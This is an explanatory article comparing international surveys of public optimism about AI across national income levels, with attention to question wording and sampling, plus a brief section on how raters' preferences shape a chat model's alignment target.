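# AI optimism and national income: what the surveys show, what might explain it, and whose preferences AI should follow

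## What surveys of AI optimism measure, and what an alignment target is

Attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely from country to country. In spring 2025 the market research company Ipsos (2025) asked people whether they agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited". In the United States 38% agreed. FlowingData (2026), quoting the news site Rest of World, gives the figure for China as 84%. Ipsos's report covers 30 countries but not China. The company supplied the Chinese data for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's yearly review of AI.

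The contrast fits a pattern found in many international surveys, in which people in lower-income countries give more hopeful answers about AI than people in rich ones. Some surveys show this pattern only faintly or not at all. The income gradient is the change in optimism from lower-income to higher-income countries, and it is negative when optimism falls as income rises. Companies that build AI have a practical reason to care about the gradient, because they train their systems to act in ways that people want, and people in Jakarta and Toronto may want different things.

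### What the questions ask

AI optimism is a person's expectation, as measured by a survey question, that AI will do more good than harm. The question matters because pollsters ask about this expectation in very different ways.

Ipsos asks respondents whether they agree with separate statements, including that AI products make them excited, that AI products make them nervous, and that AI products "have more benefits than drawbacks". A person can agree with all three. In India 65% said AI products made them excited and 65% said nervous, so at least 30% must have agreed with both. In Japan 46% said excited and 29% said nervous, so at least a quarter agreed with neither. The benefits statement comes closest to optimism as defined above, but it doesn't track excitement perfectly. In Canada 31% were excited and 40% saw more benefits than drawbacks, so some Canadians expect net good from AI products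 that don't excite them.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks people whether they are "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or equally both. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited, 32% mainly concerned, and 49% equally both. That same spring, 80% of Ipsos's Indonesian respondents agreed that AI products excited them. The two organisations also reached different sorts of Indonesians, so wording can't explain the whole 66-point gap. But Ipsos counts a person who is both excited and worried as excited, while Pew puts that person in the middle group.

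The effect of a middle option is easier to see within one country. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compiled five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. In Pew's survey, 9% were mainly excited, 52% were mainly concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said good while 55% said harm. The optimistic share of the American public is therefore 9% or 34%, depending on the question. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, despite the differences in wording.

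Other questions ask for a prediction about a whole country rather than about respondents' feelings. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll asks whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. Roupakia's *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* reports that 42% of men and 35% of women worldwide expected it mostly to help. The shares were lower in Southeast Asia, at 36% and 30%, although respondents there rank near the top of Ipsos's lists.

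People can like a product and still fear for their country. Across Ipsos's 30 countries, respondents were more optimistic about their own jobs than about their country's job market. When asked about their own job, 38% thought AI would improve it and 16% thought AI would make it worse. For the job market in their country, 31% expected improvement and 35% expected it to get worse.

Questions about society or humanity are even further removed from the respondent's own life. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey that Roser includes, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person can have that concern and still think a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, so that question is a poor measure of optimism.

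Pew and Gallup published very different findings about AI within a week of each other in September 2026. Both can be right, because a forecast about jobs is different from a general feeling about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people in Pew's 37-country survey, released on September 17, were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality. Gallup's survey, also of 37 countries, came out five days later. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern in that survey, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the countries.

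### Awareness, trust and use

It is easy to slide from optimism to three neighbouring things that surveys also record.

Awareness is whether a person has heard of AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 18% in Indonesia, where 43% had heard nothing. Pew gives respondents a one-sentence description of AI before asking, so someone who has never heard of it can still answer the question about excitement, though that answer may not mean much. Self-assessed understanding is not a substitute for a measure of awareness. In Ipsos's survey, 91% of Indonesian respondents claimed a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share of any country, while Japan had the lowest at 41%. The two countries therefore rank in opposite order on the two questions, which were put to different samples.

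Trust and excitement about AI are related but distinct. Ipsos asks whether people trust their government to regulate AI, companies to protect their personal data, and AI itself to treat people fairly. South Koreans were among the most excited respondents in its survey, at 69%, yet only 39% trusted companies that use AI to protect their data. In Pew's survey, 65% of Australians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans, but nearly equal shares (49% and 50%) were mainly concerned about AI. Within countries, however, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that people who were enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

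People can use AI a lot and still be unhappy about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Figures on use also depend on who is counted. Stanford HAI cites an online survey by the University of Melbourne in which more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, well above the level in most of Europe and North America. Across whole populations, however, Stanford HAI notes that AI adoption rises with national income.

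### Measuring a country's income

Most of the comparisons use GDP per person, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. Pew's figures run from about $2,200 in Kenya to about $86,000 in the United States. Some analysts adjust for a dollar buying more in poor countries, which raises those countries' figures considerably. Economics Observatory, a British site that explains economic research, puts Malaysia and Chile at around $36,000 after such an adjustment, far above their unadjusted figures. Adjusted figures therefore can't be compared directly with unadjusted ones.

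The alternative is to sort countries into groups by income. The World Bank does this using gross national income per person, which is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. Its classification for the year to June 2026 used 2024 incomes and counted a country as low-income at $1,135 or less, lower middle-income up to $4,495, upper middle-income up to $13,935, and high-income above that. It has since issued a new classification, based on 2025 incomes, which runs to June 2027.

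The term "lower-income" can mislead. The surveys people quote mostly leave out the poorest countries. Pew compares high-income countries with middle-income ones such as India and Indonesia, and Ipsos's list is similar. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* also points out that an average doesn't show how income is spread within a country. A software engineer in Bangalore may earn more than a shop worker in Naples, even though India is the poorer country.

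### Who gets asked

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. Surveying one is quick and cheap but leaves out everyone who is offline. A whole-population survey selects people at random from all adults, by visit, phone or address, so that each has a known chance of being chosen. Ipsos's 2025 survey used online panels. That year, Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, including Germany and Japan, and in their homes in ten others, including India, Kenya and Brazil.

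The two differ mainly in how people get into the sample, and the device they answer on matters much less. Members of Pew's US panel mostly respond online, but Pew recruited them by picking home addresses at random. Roser counts such panels as sound and excludes those that anyone can join. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites a poll open to anyone in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

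An online sign-up panel is less likely to resemble the population in a country where many people are offline than in one where nearly everyone is online. In the Melbourne survey of AI at work, the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Statisticians can give extra weight to the few rural respondents they have, but weighting can't supply the opinions of people the survey couldn't reach.

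### From countries to people

Even if every survey found that optimism falls as national income rises, that would not show that richer people are less optimistic than poorer people. In a hypothetical poor country, 60% of the poorer half and 70% of the richer half might be optimistic, while in a rich country the shares might be 35% and 45%. Average optimism would be 65% in the poor country and 40% in the rich one, but the richer half would be more optimistic in both. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is a mistake social scientists call the ecological fallacy.

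There is a hint of this in the real data. Poushter and colleagues found that, within countries, people with less education generally leaned more towards concern about AI than people with more education. Ipsos's country averages would suggest the reverse, since highly educated Canada and Sweden rank near the bottom for excitement.

Country averages also make relationships look stronger than they are among individuals. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between GDP per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight line. Squaring it gives about 0.66, so income statistically accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation between country averages. That figure doesn't apply to individuals, because every country has some people who follow AI closely and others who don't, and averaging removes those differences. The correlation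 also doesn't show that income is the cause. Rich countries tend to have older populations and more people online, and any of these factors could explain it.

### How a chat model gets its behaviour

An alignment target is what a developer trains an AI system to conform to, which may be instructions, preferences, interests, values or a written set of principles. Training a chat model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts with predicting the next word in a large amount of text. The resulting model writes fluently but has no consistent way of treating users. To give it one, developers commonly show human raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so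 the bigger the gap in scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Further training then pushes the chat model towards high-scoring answers. If 80% of raters in one country prefer A, only 30% in another do, and each country supplies half the raters, A wins 55% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. If the second country instead supplies four fifths of the raters, A wins 40% and the model learns to give answer B, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

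Developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A model can rate answers against such a document, and its ratings can replace many of the human ones. Written principles make the target easier to inspect, but somebody still has to write them and decide what a phrase like "avoid harm" means in practice. For example, if a parent asks whether an AI tutor would be good for her nine-year-old, an encouraging answer that mentions some risks and a wary answer that mentions some benefits are both reasonable, and both might satisfy the same written rule.

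The staff decide much of the rest, including which languages to collect ratings in, what instructions raters get, what to do when raters disagree, and which tests a model must pass before release. They also set the model's default behaviour, which is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. The parent with the nine-year-old will probably get the default. Each of these decisions favours someone's preferences, whether or not anyone considered whose.

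The first remaining question is whether people in lower-income countries actually expect more good from AI, or whether the surveys that show this reach people who are not typical of their countries and record their answers in unusual ways. The second is what the pattern, if it is real, implies for the alignment target.

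## Online-panel surveys: optimism falls as national income rises

The clearest evidence that people in lower-income countries expect more from AI comes from online panels. The longest-running of these surveys is the Ipsos AI Monitor, which has run every year since 2022 and covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely on average to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI and to find AI products exciting, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous.

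Region and income overlap, since most of the rich countries Ipsos surveys are in Europe and North America, but Economics Observatory looked at income directly. It plotted an earlier set of Ipsos answers against GDP per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country below about $36,000, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries, including the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands, were all richer than that. Singapore was the exception, both wealthy and strongly optimistic.

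Economics Observatory gives no correlation coefficient, and the $36,000 line is a fairly loose test, since a country where 55% of people see more benefits passes it just as one where 80% do. The site also cites a separate study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found lower expectations of AI's economic effects in more developed countries. The pattern predates the chatbot era, as Kelley and colleagues reported an early version of it in a study of eight countries with fieldwork from before 2020.

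Ipsos places the big shift in attitudes between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived. Attitudes changed little afterwards. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people whom AI products make nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% to 59%. Ipsos changed its list of countries during this period, so small changes in these averages may mean little. Changes within single countries are more reliable, and some of the larger gains came in rich countries that had started low. Agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, compared with 9 in China. The gap between countries evidently isn't fixed, though Germany and France still trailed much of Asia and Latin America in 2025.

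### Hope differs more than fear

Ipsos's questions don't show whether people in poorer countries see more good in AI or less harm. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, partly separates the two. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, roughly a thousand in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It compared 17 "emerging" economies with 30 "advanced" ones, using the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classification, which is only a rough guide to income. The emerging group includes India and Nigeria, but also the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Poland, which the World Bank counts as high-income.

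People in the emerging economies were more positive on nearly every measure of benefit. There, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, for instance by relying on their output, compared with 39% in the advanced economies. They were also more likely to use AI regularly (80% against 58%) and to report having experienced or observed benefits from it (82% against 65%). The gaps were widest for fairness, creativity and better outcomes for people, at 20 points or more.

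Gillespie and colleagues also asked respondents how AI's benefits compared with its risks for them personally. Each respondent answered about one randomly assigned subject: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. In the emerging economies, 50% said the benefits were greater, compared with 38% in the advanced economies, where 37% said the risks were greater.

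Concern about the risks was nearly the same in the two groups, at 78% in the emerging economies and 79% in the advanced ones. People in emerging economies were more likely to say they had seen or suffered job loss because of AI (46% against 34%). People in countries such as India and Nigeria expected more good from AI while reporting at least as much harm, so their optimism can't be explained by a failure to notice problems.

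The emotions people reported fit this pattern. In the emerging economies, 82% felt at least moderately optimistic and 56% at least moderately worried, compared with 61% and 64% in the advanced economies. The groups differ by 21 points on optimism but only 8 on worry. At least half of respondents felt worried in all but three of the 47 countries, often alongside optimism. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, too, excitement and nervousness were almost level worldwide, and the same people often felt both. The two feelings can also rise together. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by 2.

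The Melbourne and Ipsos surveys show opposite trends. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in late 2022, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41% in two years. Brazil dropped from 71% to 44% and India from 72% to 55%, which suggests that some of the most hopeful countries had the largest declines. Over nearly the same period, Ipsos found growing agreement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The two surveys covered different lists of countries, and only the Melbourne question offered a middle answer, so it is hard to tell from them whether the world is becoming more or less optimistic about AI.

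### Two surveys for Google

Ipsos also runs a separate survey for Google that asks people whether they are excited about AI's possibilities or concerned about its risks. They can choose either feeling alone, or "mostly" one and "somewhat" the other. Ipsos (2025) surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries in September and October 2024, and Ipsos (2026) repeated the question between September 22 and October 10, 2025, with two of the countries replaced. In the later survey, 65% chose one of the two mixed answers, 16% were only excited, and 18% were only concerned.

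The question has no neutral answer, so every respondent has to lean one way. The table combines respondents who were excited or mostly excited and shows them next to the Melbourne figures for the same countries.

| Country | IMF group | Leaning excited, 2024 (Ipsos for Google) | Leaning excited, 2025 (Ipsos for Google) | Benefits outweigh risks, 2024–25 (Gillespie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
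| Nigeria | Emerging | 87% | 80% | 74% |
| United Arab Emirates | Emerging | 76% | 71% | 53% |
| India | Emerging | 71% | 69% | 55% |
| Mexico | Emerging | 72% | 69% | 42% |
| South Korea | Advanced | 66% | 65% | 49% |
| Brazil | Emerging | 65% | 61% | 44% |
| Poland | Emerging | 57% | 56% | 42% |
| Singapore | Advanced | 57% | 56% | 47% |
| Germany | Advanced | 53% | 47% | 37% |
| Japan | Advanced | 48% | 44% | 41% |
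| United States | Advanced | 38% | 33% | 35% |

In the Google survey the relation is strong. Across all 21 countries in 2025, the average share leaning towards excitement was 66% in the eight emerging economies and 46% in the 13 advanced ones. A majority leaned that way in every emerging economy, but in only two advanced ones, South Korea and Singapore. Simply knowing which group a country belongs to accounts for about 60% of the variation between the countries' figures. (It would account for 100% if every emerging economy had one score and every advanced economy another.)

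The same calculation on the Melbourne question about benefits and risks, across 47 countries, gives a little under 40%, because the emerging economies are much less alike there. Nigeria, China and Egypt all scored above 60%, but eight of the 17 emerging economies, including Brazil, Mexico, Poland and Hungary, scored below Norway's 45%. Without the eight most hopeful emerging economies, two of which are rich Gulf states, the remaining nine average 42%, only about four points above the advanced group. The gradient on this question comes mostly from a few countries in Africa and Asia, and hardly at all from Latin America. Yet in the Google survey Mexico matched India. How steep the gradient looks therefore depends on which countries a pollster includes, and on whether the question is about excitement or about the balance of benefits and risks.

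Between the two Google surveys, the share of respondents leaning towards excitement fell in 16 of the 19 countries that took part both times. Ipsos puts the uncertainty on a single country's result at about five points either way, so Mexico's three-point fall could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for so many falls together. The share fell by about three points on average in the advanced economies and about four in the emerging ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 22 points to 21.

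### Countries that do not fit

Commentators usually name Singapore as the exception, though its enthusiasm is rather mild. In the 2025 Google survey, only 11% of Singaporeans were excited without reservation, the same share as in France and Britain. Singapore ranks higher because another 45% were mostly excited, and relatively few were simply concerned.

South Korea is a better counterexample. Only 6% of South Koreans reported concern and no other feeling, about the same as in Nigeria (5%) and far below the 32% in the United States. South Korea was also the only one of the 17 countries in the Melbourne comparison where excitement grew after 2022, from 57% to 75%. The United Arab Emirates, which was second only to Nigeria in the Google survey, is also a counterexample if countries are classified by income per person rather than by the IMF's label.

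Japan usually ranks near the bottom of these rankings, in line with the income gradient, but its low excitement looks more like indifference than alarm. When Ipsos asked what effect AI was currently having on the way people work, 32% of Japanese respondents said it was having no effect, the highest share of any country. Only 11% said the effect was negative, compared with 30% in Canada.

That difference is clearer on the question of jobs. Ipsos asked whether AI in the workplace would create jobs and help workers or eliminate jobs and hurt them, and answers across the 21 countries split evenly. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% expected new jobs in Nigeria, India, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, which is consistent with the income gradient, but also in Japan and South Korea. About two thirds expected losses in the United States and Canada. Japan's answers were closer to India's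 than to those of the United States or Canada, so national income is a poor guide to who is worried about jobs.

An earlier survey on AI and work found a plainer divide. Peter Loewen, a political scientist and now a dean at Cornell University, led the project behind the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024), which covered 21 countries. About 24,000 people took part, according to the Cornell Chronicle's *Optimism about AI lowest in US, says A&S dean*. Optimism that AI would make people's jobs easier was lowest in the developed world and much higher in developing countries, and concern was greater in the wealthier democracies. However, people who expect AI to make their jobs easier may still worry about losing them.

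People can be hopeful about AI and still want it regulated. In the 2025 Google survey, Ipsos made respondents choose between advancing science and medicine through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. Of the 19 countries that Stanford HAI charts, only India and South Africa, both among the more excited countries, had majorities for protection, at 54% and 53%. India also shows how much such answers depend on the question, because in the Melbourne survey it was the only country where fewer than half of respondents (48%) said AI needed regulating. Perhaps protecting an industry sounds more appealing than regulating a technology.

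These exceptions make it hard to treat income as the cause. People in several rich Asian countries are more positive about AI than people in rich Western ones, so part of the pattern may be due to region, or to something that varies by region, such as a country's economic outlook.

### Who the panels reach

Gillespie and colleagues matched respondents to national statistics on age, gender and region, with a few shortfalls, but could not match them on education. They report that their samples in the emerging economies contained too many university graduates, and that online respondents in such countries also tend to be younger, more urban and better off than the population.

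In the published breakdown, 87% of Indian respondents had a university degree, compared with 82% in Egypt, 78% in Nigeria and 31% in Germany. Graduates are a small minority of adults in India, so the survey represents Indian professionals better than the population as a whole. The Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian samples were also more urban than their countries' populations.

The Melbourne team compared countries again after adjusting statistically for age and education, and the differences between emerging and advanced economies remained. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that Indian graduates are hopeful only because graduates everywhere are. But the check depends most on Indians without degrees, and the survey had few of them. Only about 130 of the roughly 1,000 Indian respondents had no degree, and all of those were people who answer surveys online.

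Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and university degrees were more likely to trust and use AI. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 70% of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, against 54% of those in low-income households. If the same holds within India and Nigeria, as seems likely, panels full of affluent graduates will overstate those countries' optimism. Only surveys of whole populations can show how much of the gradient this produces.

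The Google survey sampled the United States differently from the other countries. For the 2025 fieldwork, Ipsos drew its American respondents from KnowledgePanel, a panel with random recruitment (Ipsos 2026). In the other countries it used sign-up panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing the web. It then weighted the results by gender, age, region and, where it had the data, education. The United States has the lowest excitement in the table and is the only country with a random sample, so a sceptic might suspect that the method produced the result.

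Ipsos recruited Canadians in the same way as Indians and Nigerians, and 34% of Canadians leaned towards excitement, one point more than in the United States. Canada and the United States are similar enough that the difference in recruitment probably doesn't explain why Americans rank at the bottom. Ipsos had no random sample in India or Nigeria, so we can't use the survey to check the results for the countries at the top in a comparable way.

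## Whole-population surveys: a weaker, absent or reversed pattern

The income gradient is much harder to find in surveys that sample randomly from all adults. The first large one to ask about AI was the World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In 2019 it covered more than 150,000 people in 142 countries, including many poor countries that online panels leave out. Gallup added the questions to its World Poll, whose interviewers phone people in most rich countries and visit them at home in most others, so nobody needed an internet connection to take part.

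In 2019, 41% of people worldwide expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, and 30% expected it mostly to harm them. People in Asia were more favourable than people in Western countries, as in the online panels. But Asia includes rich countries such as Japan as well as poorer ones such as Bangladesh, so this regional difference is weak evidence about how optimism varies with income.

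### More fear of harm in poorer countries

Gallup repeated the question in 2021 with about 125,000 people in 121 countries. Because of the pandemic, it did more of the interviews by phone, which excluded some of the poorest people, though far fewer than an online panel would have. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* breaks the answers down by income group and shows the opposite pattern from the panels. In low-income countries, 35% of people expected mostly harm, as did 34% in lower middle-income countries, compared with 28% worldwide.

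More people expected harm than help in four regions: Eastern Africa, Central and Western Africa, Northern Africa, and Southern Asia. Eastern Africa was the most pessimistic, with 51% expecting harm. In Eastern Asia, only 13% expected harm, while 57% expected help.

Eastern Asia accounts for a good part of the reversal. About half of the world's people live in low-income and lower middle-income countries, so if the worldwide figure weights countries by population, the share expecting harm in the richer half must have been a little over 20%. Roughly four in ten people in that richer half live in Eastern Asia, most of them in China. Without them, the share rises to somewhere in the high 20s, which removes about half of the gap between richer and poorer countries. These are rough estimates, but the American figures are consistent with them. In the United States, 34% expected harm, the same share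 as in lower middle-income countries, and 32% expected help.

Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people's financial security affects their attitudes to AI, but its evidence about individuals concerns the theft of personal information, not AI. Among internet users worldwide, 56% of those who found it very difficult to live on their income were very worried about such theft, compared with 35% of those living comfortably. Identity theft does more damage to someone with no savings, so poorer people could worry about it more without expecting more harm from AI.

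Religion is another possible explanation. Worldwide, 32% of people who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI mostly to help, compared with 48% of those who didn't. The foundation suggests religion as a possible reason for American pessimism, since 58% of Americans called it important but only 17% of people in Eastern Asia did.

In its figures, 25% of religious Americans and 43% of other Americans expected AI mostly to help. If only 17% of Americans were religious and each group kept its present views, about 40% of the country would expect this instead of 32%. The share in Eastern Asia was 57%, so by this rough estimate, religion could explain at most about a third of the gap with the United States.

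### Surveys from 2024 and 2025

In the International Social Survey Programme, research institutions put the same questions to adults in their own countries, normally using random samples. Each institution picks a method that suits its country, so some people answer an interviewer and others fill in a form. In the 2024 round, the programme asked adults in 29 countries about particular uses of AI.

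*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many human jobs. About 57% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, and about half with the idea of a robot operating on them. The Philippines, a lower middle-income country, had the highest concern on all three questions. People in Japan and South Korea, which are richer, were consistently more comfortable with the cars and the surgery, so if income alone explained these answers, higher income would make people less worried.

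Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars, but close to average on robotic surgery. These questions don't directly measure optimism as defined here, because a person can refuse to ride in a driverless car and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers, and the rest was between people living in the same country. Everyone in a country has the same national income, so national income can't explain any of the variation within it. On these questions, it could account for at most 7% of the variation between individuals, even if the country averages lined up perfectly with GDP. The much larger figures for the online panels, such as 60% for the Google survey, are shares of the variation between country averages, so they don't conflict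 with this.

The UN Development Programme also ran a survey in 21 countries for its 2025 Human Development Report. It grouped countries by an index of income, schooling and life expectancy. In the countries with low or medium scores, 70% of respondents expected AI to make them more productive, and two thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. Neither question measured whether people think AI will do more good than harm, so these results deserve little weight here.

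Pew's 2025 survey is a better test. Between January and April that year, Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, nearly all of them by phone or in their homes. Across all 25 countries in the survey, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, a median of 42% were equally concerned and excited, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned.

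Poushter and colleagues found that about half of adults in each of the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. Four of those five countries are high-income, but this is weak evidence of an income gradient, because 16 of the 25 countries surveyed are high-income and five chosen at random would include about three. Brazil's result also fits poorly with the online panels, since 61% of Brazilians in the 2025 Google survey leaned towards excitement.

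At the low end, Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 16% of people in South Korea, a rich country, and 19% in India, a poor one, were mainly concerned about AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* adds that concern outweighed excitement everywhere except in Israel and South Korea, both high-income countries.

So at most 19% of Indians were mainly excited, and at least 62% gave the middle answer or didn't answer. India's low level of concern therefore isn't a sign of high optimism.

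Poushter and colleagues also found more concern among older people, women and people who use the internet less often. Online panels include few infrequent internet users, who are more common in poorer countries.

### Pew's 2026 survey

Pew Research Center's 2026 survey of 37 countries comes closest of the whole-population surveys to confirming the income gradient. It was probably part of the same round of fieldwork as Pew's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, which used national samples and interviewed people by phone, face to face and online. Pew normally recruits its online respondents at random.

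Lippert reports that concerns about AI were especially widespread in high-income countries. Across the survey, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it, and Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that this view was also more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs, making it the third most pessimistic country on that question, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

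Pew's survey, which has far better coverage than the online panels, found a difference in the same direction. This is evidence against the gradient being purely a result of who signs up for online surveys. But Pew compared only high-income and middle-income countries, while the reversal in the World Risk Poll was strongest in low-income and lower middle-income countries.

It is also unclear whether Pew found more fear in rich countries or less hope. In 2025, Pew asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement. If people in two countries are equally worried but those in the poorer one are more excited, fewer of them will say they are more concerned than excited, and the richer country will look more fearful. Gillespie and colleagues asked about concern on its own in their online survey and found nearly the same level in advanced and emerging economies.

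Low awareness could produce a similar result, because people who have heard nothing about AI are unlikely to have strong concerns about it. In 2025, 43% of Indonesians had heard nothing about AI. Lippert reports that awareness has since grown, and that concern has also grown in some places. If concern rises in middle-income countries as more people there hear about AI, the difference Pew found may shrink.

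### Gallup's "worried West"

Gallup worked with Microsoft on a 37-country survey. The questions are part of the World Poll, which normally interviews people by phone or at home. According to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026. The survey will eventually cover 140 countries, but the first results don't include India, Australia or Malaysia.

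Gallup tested its questions in long interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025 (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). An abstract definition of AI confused people, so Gallup instead described common uses, such as writing text and making images, and named tools that people in each country would know.

Gallup also tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, and many refused to choose. One Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup switched to separate yes-or-no questions about different feelings. Like the Ipsos statements, these let a person with mixed feelings count towards both the positive and the negative totals.

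Positive feelings about AI led almost everywhere, but curiosity was by far the most common feeling, and people can be curious about AI without expecting any good from it. The questions about AI's effects come closer to measuring optimism, and the answers were less positive. Chalfant reports that in 25 countries most adults who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, while in only 18 countries most expected it to benefit their country.

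Gallup's results do not fit a simple income gradient well. Positive feelings were most common in China (90%), Singapore (89%) and Kenya (87%), and Singapore's GDP per person is dozens of times Kenya's. The three countries where negative feelings outnumbered positive ones were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that people in places with a lot of stress and worry may carry that mood into their feelings about AI. Gallup's data can't separate this general mood from feelings about AI itself.

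Region predicts attitudes to AI better than income does, at least among rich countries. Diego-Rosell listed the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta among the most worried countries, and said that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". In the United States 74% felt worried, as did 64% of people in Canada who knew of AI. Only 36% of Americans thought AI would mainly help their country, compared with 77% in Singapore.

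"Western" may be too broad for this group. English is a main or official language in all seven countries, counting the United States, except the Netherlands. Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results from Germany or France, and those would show whether the worry extends across Western Europe or is mostly found where people read the same English-language news.

People who haven't heard of AI skip Gallup's questions about it, so even with a perfect random sample, the figures would describe only the better-informed part of a population. In the median country 81% had heard of AI tools, but the share varies, and Lau and Nugroho expected many countries to have little experience with AI. If 60% of adults in a hypothetical poor country have heard of AI and 70% of those expect it to help, the hopeful make up 42% of all adults. If 95% of adults in a rich country have heard of it and 50% of those are hopeful,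 they make up about 48%. The survey would show the poor country as far more optimistic, at 70% against 50%, even though a smaller share of its adults is hopeful.

It is hard to tell whether opinion in Africa has changed. In 2021, 51% of people in Eastern Africa expected AI mostly to harm their country, and five years later Gallup found that 87% of Kenyans had positive feelings about AI. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and Kenyans may well have become more hopeful. But Kenya is only one country in the region, Gallup's figure leaves out people who hadn't heard of AI, and someone can have positive feelings about AI, such as curiosity, and still expect it to do harm.

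### Belief in science and the World Values Survey

The most recently published evidence comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project whose teams mostly interview random samples of adults face to face. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed early data from the survey's eighth round, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey's question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity is close to optimism as defined here. About 12% of respondents had not heard of AI.

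Flanders and Nungsari first built statistical models that used people's answers on other subjects to predict who would judge AI favourably. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor when they pooled all the respondents, and among the leading predictors in each of the 24 countries. Education, access to information, openness, attitudes to decision-making by experts, and trust in particular institutions also helped, but their importance varied from country to country.

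They then sorted respondents into 11 profiles based on values and social position, leaving out opinions about AI so that the profiles would not differ on AI by design. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles, and most of the disagreement about AI was between people with the same profile.

The same value could also be linked to different views of AI in different groups. Secular reasoning went with a favourable view among people whom the study calls "secular moderate pluralists", but there was weaker evidence that it went with a less favourable view among its "institution-trusting civic joiners".

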